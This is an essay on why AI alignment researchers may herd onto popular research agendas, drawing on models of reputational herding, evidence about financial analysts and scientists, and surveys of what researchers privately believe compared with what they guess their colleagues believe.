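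Dai questioned whether people should have deferred to Yudkowsky. By Dai's account, several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements were visibly mistaken at the time, and Dai had written against them. Yudkowsky had thought that a small team could win a race to build safe AI, had not worried enough that the attempt would inspire competitors, and had expected faster progress on problems such as decision theory. He had also written so confidently that he encouraged others to defer. Dai thought that someone about to devote a career to AI safety could have studied these questions first, even though nobody can become an expert on everything.

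Benson-Tilsen answered that each of them was hard enough to take up a career, and that a young person new to the field could not have settled them. Dai then suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background but less good at choosing a direction, and that people had mistaken the first skill for the second. Newcomers could have learned from his writing and still made up their own minds. Benson-Tilsen regarded the quality of the explanations as strong evidence of good strategy, and saw no contradiction in saying that Yudkowsky was the best strategist and that people deferred to him too much.

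Benson-Tilsen, who had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, objected that Dai was attacking a defence of deference that the post did not contain. Dai conceded a misunderstanding but pointed to the sentence "We don't have to stop deferring, to avoid this correlated failure". Dai also asked why people had deferred, and whether part of the reason was that an organisation Yudkowsky founded was paying them. Benson-Tilsen replied that everyone has to defer on most things and that people naturally want to stay in step with their group, but that being paid had felt like a reason to defer less. Benson-Tilsen then banned Dai from commenting on future posts, citing negligent reading, but later withdrew that description of Dai's comments.

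The two remedies address different problems. If 20 people say they work on decision theory because Yudkowsky does, a listener will correctly count one opinion, but 20 people are still working on decision theory. Openness fixes the double counting and makes the view easier to criticise, but it doesn't by itself spread people across more agendas. Dai's proposal would, and the time it takes seems worth spending on a choice this large. Suppose someone who plans to spend ten years on an agenda has a 60% chance of having picked a sound one. Using three months of that time to investigate first would be worthwhile if it raised the chance to just under 62%.

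Benson-Tilsen followed up with practical advice in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). People who change a probability because of others' opinions should also give their earlier figure. They should say where they got an idea, so that nobody counts it twice. They can reasonably refer a critic to the person whose view they have adopted, and can say what would make them stop trusting that person. Benson-Tilsen had mentored newcomers in several alignment programmes and watched them go around workshops asking established researchers what to work on, which the post calls "downloading a consensus", but never found a way to make them see why this mattered. A former mentee replied that people can see why it matters and still defer, because open dissent hurts them socially and financially.

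### How much weight a pioneer deserves

Benson-Tilsen and Dai disagreed mainly about Yudkowsky's judgement, which others had already tried to assess from his record. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe no more weight than the view of any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel was especially concerned that newcomers might defer to a famous figure without knowing how widely opinions in the field varied.

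Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's dramatic predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001, he thought his small team would probably build an AI beyond human level by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate, he described a small group writing a self-improving program that would quickly transform the world with little computing power. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

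The list was one-sided, as Garfinkel said from the start, and a fuller one would have made Yudkowsky look better. After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that the post did not properly weigh these errors against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights, and so did not adequately support its main claim. Garfinkel still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, or may have been early only because they were too confident.

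The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that, for anyone who breaks new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records had never made a bold claim. Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been exceptionally good at finding such ideas. Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker does not necessarily estimate probabilities unusually reliably, and that the community by then needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

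Dai similarly distinguishes explaining the background from choosing a direction. This suggests that someone choosing an agenda could rely on a pioneer for questions and arguments to examine, and on people with good forecasting records for probabilities, though few such records exist for alignment agendas.

Ngo also saw a danger in judging people by their past errors. Those who report all-things-considered beliefs stay close to the consensus and rarely look foolish, while those who report independent impressions are sometimes badly wrong in public. Newcomers who choose whom to trust on this basis will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and will discount the people who supplied the original ideas.

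## Reputation and career incentives to follow the majority

Reputational herding means following the majority to avoid looking incompetent, even when one's own evidence points the other way. Newcomers who stay close to the consensus rarely look foolish, which matters if they need a job or a grant. Unlike researchers who defer to a prominent colleague and come to share that colleague's view, those who conform to protect their reputations may still think the majority is wrong.

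### Failing together and failing alone

The standard explanation comes from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), which showed that managers who care how future employers will rate them may rationally copy one another's investments and ignore their own good evidence. In the model, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. Only the able managers receive signals that carry information about whether an investment will pay off, and the rest receive noise.

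Able managers also tend to receive the same signal because they "observe a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides on the model). When they are wrong, they are usually wrong together, because the same unforeseeable event misled them all. An employer who sees two managers make the same mistake can blame bad luck, but a manager who makes a mistake alone looks incompetent.

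The same reasoning applies to Lena, a junior researcher who has to choose an agenda after her mentor has chosen one, and who will later apply for a job:

- One of two agendas, A and B, is sound, and each is equally likely to be the sound one.
- The hiring panel thinks that Lena and her mentor each have a 50% chance of being able.
- An able researcher's signal is right 80% of the time, and a less able researcher's is right 50% of the time.
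- If both are able, they receive the same signal. Otherwise, their signals are independent once the truth is fixed.
- The panel sees both choices, later learns which agenda was sound, and revises its opinion of Lena. She cares only about that opinion.

The mentor follows his signal and picks A, but Lena's signal favours B. The two signals are equally reliable, so she now thinks the agendas are equally likely to be sound. If the panel assumes that both researchers followed their signals, it will give Lena these chances of being able:

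| Which agenda is sound | Lena joins her mentor on A | Lena picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 13% |
| B | 46% | 53% |
| Average | 56% | 33% |

Suppose Lena disagrees with her mentor and turns out to be wrong. Two able researchers would have agreed, so the panel has three possibilities left, which were equally likely at the start. The chance that the mentor is right and Lena is wrong is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 if only the mentor is able, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 if only Lena is able, and 0.25 if neither is. The probability that Lena is able is therefore 0.10/0.75, or 13%. If she agrees with her mentor and they are both wrong, the panel still puts that probability at 46%. Even when she is right, the panel rates her lower if her mentor was wrong than if they were both right, because any disagreement proves that at least one of them is not able.

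A sensible panel will realise that anyone in Lena's position would join A whatever her signal was. The panel therefore learns nothing from her choice of A, and its opinion of her stays at 50%. She still joins A, because she can expect only 33% if she picks B and the panel takes this as an honest report of her signal.

Lena might not pick B even with much stronger evidence for it. If she has run an extra experiment that the panel doesn't know about, picking B will improve her expected rating only when she is more than about 92% sure that B is sound. Disagreeing with a distinguished mentor lowers her expected rating further. If the panel is 80% sure that the mentor is able, the average rating for contradicting him falls from 33% to 17%.

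### What the result depends on

Now suppose that able researchers' signals are independent. The panel then gives Lena 62% if she was right and 29% if she was wrong, whatever her mentor did. Since she thinks the agendas are equally likely to be sound, she expects 45% from either choice and has no reason to hide her signal. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that reputational herding requires able people's errors to be correlated.

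Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this conclusion holds only in a special case. In Lena's example, the two agendas must start out equally likely to be sound. If A starts with a 55% chance of being sound, the two conflicting signals cancel out and leave that chance at 55%. Lena then expects a rating of 47% if she picks A and 43% if she picks B, so she follows her mentor even though the signals are independent. With more than two kinds of signal, herding can occur without correlated signals even if the options start out equal.

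Someone who only wanted to pick the sound agenda would also choose A at 55%. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that in simple cases like this, reputational herding and an information cascade produce the same choices. They can differ when one option is worth more than the other. Suppose B, if sound, would be twice as valuable as A. A researcher who cared about results would pick B, because its expected value is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, compared with 0.55 for A. But Lena's panel rewards her for being right regardless of how valuable the agenda is, so she still picks A. This is a problem for alignment, where people often defend an unpopular agenda as a long shot that would matter a great deal if it worked.

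Slow feedback also favours agreement. Alignment researchers may wait years to learn whether an agenda was sound, far longer than most fellowships last. A panel that has to hire before then can judge Lena only by whether she agreed with her mentor. Able people are right more often, so they agree with each other more often, even when their signals are independent. Starting from even odds that she is able, the panel would raise its estimate to 54% if she agreed and lower it to 45% if she disagreed.

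An information cascade can form without correlated signals or a hiring panel. Omar copied Maya and Noor because he wanted to pick the sound agenda, and convincing evidence for B would have changed his mind. Lena may already have that evidence and still pick A. Publishing more results would therefore do more to end a cascade than to change the choice of someone in Lena's position, unless the results also persuaded the panel.

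### When standing out pays

Lena knew no more about her own ability than the panel did. If people do have private knowledge of their ability, the confident ones can gain by disagreeing. Ottaviani and Sørensen calculate when this happens. Let θ be the panel's initial probability that a researcher is able, and h the probability that a confident researcher privately assigns to herself. If she contradicts her mentor and the panel can tell that she is one of the confident ones, it will on average rate her at

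h(1 − θ) / (1 − θh)

If she follows him, her rating stays at θ. When θ is 50%, disagreeing raises her rating if h is above two thirds. For example, if h is 80%, her rating rises to 67%. If able people's signals are independent, as in the second version of Lena's case, the threshold for h is lower, at about 55%.

Once confident people follow their own signals, the panel starts to treat disagreement as a sign of confidence. Some less promising researchers will then contradict their mentors to look confident, although their signals don't justify it. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding". The field loses information this way, as it does when people copy others against their own evidence.

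Prizes can give people another reason to stand out. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) argues that if the most accurate forecaster gets nearly all the attention, forecasters may exaggerate whatever sets them apart. This lowers their chance of winning, but if they win, they share the attention with fewer people. Suppose agenda A has an 80% chance of being the sound one and agenda B has a 20% chance, and the researchers on the sound agenda divide a fixed amount of fame equally. If nine researchers are on A and nobody is on B, a tenth can expect 0.8/10 = 0.08 of the fame from joining A and 0.2 from working alone on B.

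Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, showed that the strongest and the weakest managers may be the ones who innovate. Employers can judge a manager who takes the standard approach more accurately, because they can compare that manager with many others. How much a manager values an accurate judgement depends on how close they are to losing their job. In a hypothetical fellowship, anyone who scores at least 50 is renewed, and the score equals the fellow's ability plus or minus some luck. On the standard agenda, luck moves the score up or down by 5 points. An unusual agenda adds 5 points on average, but luck moves the score up or down by 20.

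| Ability | Score on the standard agenda | Score on the unusual agenda | Safer choice for renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 or 45, never renewed | 25 or 65, renewed half the time | Unusual |
| 60 | 55 or 65, always renewed | 45 or 85, renewed half the time | Standard |
| 90 | 85 or 95, always renewed | 75 or 115, always renewed | Either |

The weakest fellow chooses the alternative agenda because they need a lucky result, and the strongest chooses it because they can take the extra 5 points without risking anything. The fellow in the middle sticks to the standard agenda, even though the alternative is better on average. If most fellows are in the middle, most will stick to the standard agenda.

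The reward largely determines which of these results applies. Someone who needs a first job and only has to seem good enough to get it has reason to stay with the majority, while someone with a secure post who hopes to become famous has more reason to leave it. The same person could move from one position to the other over a career.

### Analysts, newsletters and chemists

Financial analysts are convenient to study because they publish forecasts that can later be checked. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts of company earnings. The same was true of bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Consistent with these incentives, inexperienced analysts stayed closer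 to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often.

Inexperienced analysts might also stay close to the consensus because they know less and sensibly give more weight to what others think. That would explain their forecasts, but not why employers punished boldness in equally accurate analysts. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were bolder if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer. The bold forecasts were also more accurate, so investors lost useful information when analysts kept to the consensus. The penalty for boldness may have weakened since, because analysts whose forecasts were both bold and inaccurate seem to have become less likely to leave the profession after 2003.

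Evidence from investment newsletters is less consistent. Graham (1999), in *Herding among investment newsletters*, tested whether newsletter writers followed the recommendations of Value Line, a prominent investment adviser. Writers were more likely to do so if they had low ability, a high reputation, or signals that were highly correlated with others'. The reputation result seems to conflict with the findings on analysts, which showed that established analysts were bolder. Perhaps a respected writer has more to lose from a conspicuous mistake, while an experienced analyst is secure enough to survive one. Jaffe and Mahoney (1999), in *The Performance of Investment Newsletters*, looked for similar recommendations across newsletters and found little if any herding. The two papers could both be correct if some writers follow a leader but newsletters as a whole don't move together.

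Laboratory evidence also counts against a large effect. When experimenters compared investors who had a reputation to protect with investors who didn't, a sizeable fraction followed the trend in both settings, and reputational concerns did not seem to add much herding.

The most relevant evidence on research careers comes from chemistry and biomedicine. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used about 6.5 million abstracts to build a network linking chemicals that appear in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles repeated a known pairing, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature. These proportions hardly changed over the period, even though the ratio of untried to known pairings among known chemicals rose from 22 to 1 to 188 to 1.

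Novel papers received more citations on average. Foster and colleagues asked whether the extra citations made up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. They couldn't observe failed projects, so they calculated how often a risky project would have to succeed to match a conventional one. The last column below applies their figures to a conventional project with an 80% chance of publication.

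| Type of project | Mean citations if published | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Only known pairings | 8.38 | 80% |
| At least one new pairing of known chemicals | 11.00 | 61% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed this often, so a scientist who wanted as many citations as possible would probably do conventional work. Scientists take more risks than they would if that were their only goal. Winners of 137 scientific prizes, and scientists who wrote the most cited papers, made unusual links more often than others, which suggests that some people gamble on a major success. This fits the models in which a large prize rewards standing out.

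A chemist may return to a known pairing because it still raises the best questions, so conventional work isn't necessarily herding. The data also leave out projects that failed, so scientists probably attempt more risky work than the 85.8% figure suggests. PsyPost's *Pressure to ‘publish or perish’ may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015) reports that, in the published version of the study, more than 60% of papers contained no new connection. Foster and colleagues recommend loosening the tie between job security and output, and funding people instead of projects. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), Evans explains that a scientist funded this way could spread risk across several projects. An alignment researcher could then pursue a safe line of work alongside a doubtful one, whereas a grant for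 a single project would force a choice between them.

### Who decides on careers in alignment

A newcomer to alignment usually first faces a gatekeeper when applying for a fellowship. MATS mentors review their own applicants, so an applicant who questions a mentor's research agenda is judged by that same mentor. The mentor may well enjoy the argument, but the applicant can't be sure of that in advance, so an application that accepts the agenda looks safer.

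Several of the mentors work at the AI companies where fellows hope to get jobs. The incentives continue after a fellow is hired, because outsiders often can't see how well someone has done on unpublished work. *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* (Stratton, 2026) analyses such jobs. If only the current employer knows that a manager has done well, competing employers have no reason to offer more, so the manager's pay rises little. If the manager does badly, pay falls a lot or the manager has to leave. Managers therefore prefer projects that reveal little about their ability, including ones their colleagues have chosen and ones where nobody can tell who did what.

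Stratton's model concerns middle managers, but a researcher on a large internal safety team is in a similar position. The effect is weaker for people with strong bargaining power, who probably include many experienced AI researchers now, and it should also be weaker for those who publish under their own names. So the model fits a junior employee on confidential work much better than a well-known scientist.

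Researchers who need conference papers for a job application have a reason to prefer interpretability to agent foundations. The three leading machine-learning conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and they have published far more papers on interpretability. But nobody seems to have published acceptance rates for each safety agenda, so the difference could arise because reviewers reject agent foundations papers or because researchers rarely submit them.

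Philanthropic funding is heavily concentrated. Among the safety papers at those conferences, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The next most common philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. An applicant rejected by the largest funder therefore has few comparable places to try. However, the 120 papers are only about 5% of the roughly 2,300 whose full text the compilers could check, and about a fifth of those with a known link to a safety organisation or funder. Most researchers who publish safety papers at these conferences evidently don't rely on Open Philanthropy for that work, although acknowledgements can miss money that arrived through a fellowship. Open Philanthropy's preferences probably matter most to independent researchers and small organisations, which have no university or company to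 pay them.

The organisations behind the papers are more varied, and none comes close to directing the conference literature. MATS leads with 48 papers, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The compilers credited fellowships even if a paper mentioned them only in its acknowledgements, which favours MATS.

### What researchers say about the incentives

One mechanistic interpretability researcher wrote that the "mech interp bubble is real" and claimed to have lived in it. The researcher said that people drift towards increasingly esoteric questions that make sense to others in the field but have little to do with important problems elsewhere, and that someone working on sparse autoencoders outside a big lab will probably find that nobody beyond the specialty is interested. The researcher had picked up good habits, such as guarding against self-deception,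 but doubted that the work had taught them much about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, and stressed that this was only one person's experience.

If the account is typical, researchers whose skills appeal mainly to insiders have a career incentive to stay in their agenda that does not depend on reputational herding. They would have to start again if they changed agendas, even if no employer punished disagreement. They also depend on insiders for references and jobs, which gives them a reason to keep their doubts quiet. This researcher still criticised the specialty in public, so the pressure did not silence everyone.

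An advocate of theoretical work argued that newcomers should understand the choice between theory and mainstream alignment research. The advocate described mainstream research as "more tractable, feedbacked, well-resourced, and populated" than theory, but said it inevitably keeps to questions that are easy to study. The researcher John Wentworth makes the same criticism of much of the field. The advocate wanted far more money to go to talented newcomers with their own approach to the central difficulties, even at the expense of existing programmes.

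Another participant in the discussion thought that many questions remain unstudied simply because the field is small. They guessed that between 100 and 1,000 people work on interpretability full-time, and each can pursue only a few of the possible topics. They also suspected that funders would more readily support theorists whose ideas yielded testable predictions. That preference would be reasonable, but it would also favour theories that yield predictions about today's models.

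### Whether the incentives change what people work on

These accounts and models give alignment researchers a plausible motive to follow the majority, but nobody has measured how often they act on it. People who take a job in a popular agenda may believe in it, and those who don't believe in it may have gone elsewhere. Hong and colleagues could separate boldness from inaccuracy because companies regularly report their earnings. Alignment has no comparable record of which researchers were right, so it is hard to tell whether an employer who rejects an unusual applicant is punishing dissent or has spotted weak work.

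Fellowship programmes could help distinguish career incentives from cascades by asking applicants to rank agendas privately before seeing the list of mentors, then comparing those rankings with the agendas they chose. They could repeat the comparison once some of these people had permanent jobs. If career incentives had pulled people away from the work they thought best, those with secure jobs should move back towards their original rankings more often than those without. If a cascade had drawn them to the popular agenda instead, job security should make no such difference, because they would have believed that agenda was the better choice. The comparison would need to allow for people changing their minds as they learned more.

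Many funders and programmes also try to counteract the pressure to follow the majority. MATS, for example, decided to make its programme less dominated by interpretability. Effective altruists treat neglectedness as a reason to support a cause, since an extra researcher can do more where few others are working. A single large funder can help, because it can see most of the applications and deliberately keep several agendas alive. A field with many small funders could still be uniform if they all copied one another.

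How much this helps a junior researcher depends on what comes after the grant. In the example with correlated signals, picking B lowered Lena's expected rating from 50% to 33%. If her chance of a permanent job equalled her rating, she would have to value a job on B one and a half times as much as a job on A to make up for this. A one-year grant is unlikely to be enough if the employers she applies to afterwards all work on A. A funder that wants people to take up neglected agendas would probably have to support them for several years, or persuade employers to judge the quality of the work separately from the choice of agenda.

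Funders can also start a new herd by publishing a list of neglected topics, because applicants who need money have good reason to propose something from it. If 20 of them move to the same topic, their work will differ from the majority's, but their choices will still reflect the funder's judgement rather than 20 independent judgements.

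## Doubts that researchers keep to themselves

Lena joined her mentor's agenda although her own signal favoured the other one, and anyone who saw her choice would have counted her as a supporter. If many people in a specialty act as she did, each can overestimate how convinced the others are, and newcomers may defer to an apparent consensus that few people share. Psychologists call this misjudgement of what others privately think pluralistic ignorance. It can keep a herd of researchers working on an agenda after most of them have stopped believing in it.

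### Silence, false praise and misjudged opinion

Suppose Ravi works on interpretability and has come to doubt that it will make AI systems safer. If he keeps this to himself at a workshop, he is simply silent. If he tells a funder that the agenda excites him more than ever, he is doing what the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, which means stating a preference in public that differs from one's private one because the public one is more acceptable. Such silence or praise leads to pluralistic ignorance only when many people take it at face value. If Ravi's colleagues know that everybody exaggerates to funders, they will discount his praise and may judge his opinion correctly.

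Pluralistic ignorance can also arise when everyone is honest. *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, a 2023 review, explains that members of a large group see only some of the others, and that the most visible people often hold the group's characteristic views most strongly. In 1972, students at Vassar, a liberal American college, thought their peers were more liberal than they were, apparently because the most liberal students and staff were also the most vocal. The same could happen on a forum. When one commenter said that nearly the whole AI safety community seemed very excited about mechanistic interpretability, another replied that they weren't excited about it themselves, and suspected that enthusiasts posted more.

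In small groups, where people can all see one another, the mistake is in interpreting what others do. Someone who hides their doubts out of embarrassment tends to assume that others are quiet because they have none. Suppose Ravi initially thinks that each of his 20 colleagues is equally likely to be a sceptic or a supporter of a research agenda, and that supporters never criticise it. If sceptics criticise it in public only 10% of the time, a colleague's silence multiplies the odds that they are a sceptic by 0.9, which lowers the probability from 50% to 47%. If Ravi wrongly believes that sceptics speak up 80% of the time, he will lower his estimate to 17%. When all 20 stay silent, he will conclude that about three are sceptics, though he should expect nine or ten.

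People also overestimate how clearly they have expressed a doubt. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes studies in which managers overestimated how clear their negative feedback was, but not how clear their positive feedback was. A researcher who writes that a method "needs further validation" may think this is a clear warning, while readers take it as a routine remark.

### Students, husbands and company directors

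The best-known studies are by Prentice and Miller (1993), who asked students at Princeton University how comfortable they felt with drinking habits on campus and how comfortable the average student felt. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999) reports that students rated themselves much less comfortable than the average student. They can't all have been right, because the average student's comfort is the average of all the students' own comfort levels. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) gives figures from an earlier survey that showed the same pattern. Fewer than 20% of students chose one of the two most permissive statements about drinking as their own view, but over 60% chose one of them as the general view on campus.

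These misjudgements seemed to affect what students thought and did. Prentice and Miller followed second-year students from September to December and found that the men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. In another of their studies, done just after Princeton banned beer kegs, students who felt out of step with their peers were less willing to collect signatures against the ban or spend time discussing a protest.

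An experiment by Miller and McFarland, which Wardwell also describes, is closer to what researchers do. Participants read an almost incomprehensible article that they expected to discuss later, and could ask the experimenter for help if they had serious trouble with it. They predicted that 37% of the others would ask, but nobody did. Company boards can have a similar problem. According to Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, Westphal and Bednar found in 2005 that directors of struggling firms privately doubted their firm's strategy but assumed the others were confident in it. The firms kept failing strategies for longer than the directors individually thought wise.

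Most such studies compare what people report about themselves with what they guess about others, so part of the gap may come from people misreporting their own views or habits. For example, *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* cites a nationwide American study in which 71% of students overestimated how much their peers drank. If students understated their own drinking, some of their guesses about others were more accurate than they appeared.

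*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether correcting people's beliefs about others' opinions changes what they do. The researchers invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, to sessions of 30 people from the same area of the city. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Without the correction, 23% chose the service, and the correction raised this by 9 percentage points. All of the increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

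Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of men who had received the correction had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the wives of men who had not. The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work. To check whether men were hiding their real views, the researchers surveyed a national sample of about 1,500. They asked half of the men only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so these men didn't have to reveal their opinion on any one statement. Estimated support was 80% by this method and 82% when the researchers asked directly. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely repeated the main finding but found different patterns for questions about how mothers' work affects families.

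Bursztyn and colleagues also found that men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged others' views very little, while men who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly. Alignment researchers constantly argue about research agendas, so they probably know one another's opinions fairly well, except on points they avoid discussing.

### Ten sceptics and one change of threshold

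Whether doubts become public can depend on a single person, as an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. Suppose ten researchers privately doubt an agenda, and each will say so only once a certain number of others have. These thresholds range from 0 to 9, with one researcher at each. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1 to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken.

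Now raise one threshold from 1 to 2.

| Thresholds | Average threshold | Private sceptics | Public critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 10 | 1 |

The first researcher still speaks, but everyone else now waits until at least two people have spoken. A newcomer who counted public critics would think the second group had far more faith in the agenda, although all ten people doubt it in both cases and only one has become slightly more cautious.

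One more public critic would be enough to end the silence. If an outsider publishes a critique, there are two public critics, so the two researchers with a threshold of 2 speak, and the rest follow. An anonymous poll might also work if people are waiting to find out how many others share their doubt. Each sceptic would learn that nine others share it, and nobody's threshold is higher than nine.

Researchers in a specialty could therefore stay quiet for years and then turn critical of its agenda within weeks, even if nobody has found new evidence against it. Unlike people in an information cascade, the ten researchers already don't believe in the agenda, and they learn only that others don't either.

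### Language researchers and their guesses about colleagues

A survey can detect pluralistic ignorance by asking people both what they think and what they expect others to think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2023) reports a survey of this kind, run in May and June 2022, in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of the field would agree.

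| Statement | Expected to agree | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| The field focuses too much on performance on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| A top-five system of 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% |
| Most recent research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% |
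| Most recent research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track | 35% | 42% |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |

Respondents greatly overestimated their colleagues' support for scaling and for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Seven in eight thought researchers already put too much effort into raising benchmark scores, but a student choosing a project to please the field might still have tried to raise one.

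The size of the gaps depends partly on how the survey worked. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five ranges, such as 80–100%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. People with no idea will tend to choose the middle range, which moves the average towards 50% and could explain part of the error on scaling and benchmarks. It can't explain why respondents expected only a minority to call most NLP research dubious when two thirds did. It also can't explain why they underestimated doubts about explainable models and interpretability, since those guesses were further from 50% than the true figures.

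Michael and colleagues note that researchers learn about their field largely from invited talks, panel discussions and social media, which amplify already prominent people. Respondents guessed much more accurately on AGI and language understanding, which people in the field were openly arguing about. The average guess on each was within two percentage points of the truth, which fits the Saudi finding about frequent discussion.

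The hidden majority was not necessarily right. When the results appeared in 2023, Michael and colleagues noted that more training data had already brought further gains, so the few who had believed in scaling may have judged better than the majority. Correcting pluralistic ignorance lets researchers see what their colleagues believe, but they still have to work out whether those beliefs are true.

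### Alignment researchers and their guesses about colleagues

Two years after the NLP survey, the company AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers for their own views and for their estimates of their colleagues' views. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that respondents misjudged one another on several subjects. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did. They generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance AI capabilities, but expected the community to agree. They also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how highly others valued intelligence compared with qualities such as a strong work ethic.

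Their guesses about research agendas were accurate. Respondents considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising, followed by work on training and adjusting current models, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and finally theoretical approaches.

The accuracy of the guesses counts against the simplest claim of pluralistic ignorance about agendas, which is that most researchers privately doubt interpretability but stay with it because they think everyone else believes in it. If that were true, they would have rated it much lower than they expected others to. The survey method can detect such a gap, as it did in a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists. They expected the community to rate AI risk as a cause at 4.43 out of 5 on average, but the actual average was 3.84. Their guesses about causes matched the largest funders' spending better than they matched members'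 own opinions.

Most of the alignment researchers also did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. This is consistent with their ranking, since someone can consider interpretability the best available option and still expect it to fall short. Berg and colleagues suspect that people prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. They may be right, but the survey did not measure motives, and AE Studio has an interest in this explanation because it pursues neglected approaches.

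The survey doesn't rule out other forms of hidden doubt. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents through a post on LessWrong, so people who had stopped reading the forum had little chance to take part. One reader suspected that the respondents were more junior and less involved in the field than the label "alignment researcher" suggests. The survey team replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

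Even a perfect survey of current researchers would miss those who have left. Suppose 100 people work on an agenda, 40 come to doubt it, and 30 of the doubters move to other work. A survey of the remaining 70 would find 10 doubters, or 14%, and everyone might guess that figure correctly. But a newcomer would most want to know what share of the people who tried the agenda came to doubt it, which is 40%.

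The survey's categories were also broad, so a respondent who rated interpretability highly might still have doubted sparse autoencoders, whose public critics mostly came later. The Princeton men's attitudes drifted towards a norm they had imagined, and some researchers may likewise have come to share an enthusiasm that they at first only attributed to others. If so, their own ratings would have matched their guesses about colleagues by 2024.

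Researchers who accurately guess their colleagues' views may still be herding through information cascades or deference, because people who follow others in these ways sincerely believe in the popular agenda and can predict that their colleagues do too.

### Why doubts may go unpublished

If some researchers have private doubts, they may have ordinary reasons not to publish them, apart from any risk to their careers. A careful critique can take weeks to write, and most of the benefit goes to other people. In a small field, it may criticise the work of friends. A doubter may also worry that funders will respond to a critique of one agenda by giving less to the whole field. People who lose faith in an agenda often move to something else and post less about it, which leaves the discussion to those who still believe in it.

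These reasons are plausible, but critics have published strong attacks on popular agendas and found a receptive audience. The best example is "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", a 2023 LessWrong post that examined the ways interpretability might reduce catastrophic risk and rejected nearly all of them. It also argued that too many junior researchers' projects were on interpretability, and that the agenda encouraged people to build dangerous systems first and align them afterwards. The post proposed other ways to deal with deceptive models, along with more work on coordination.

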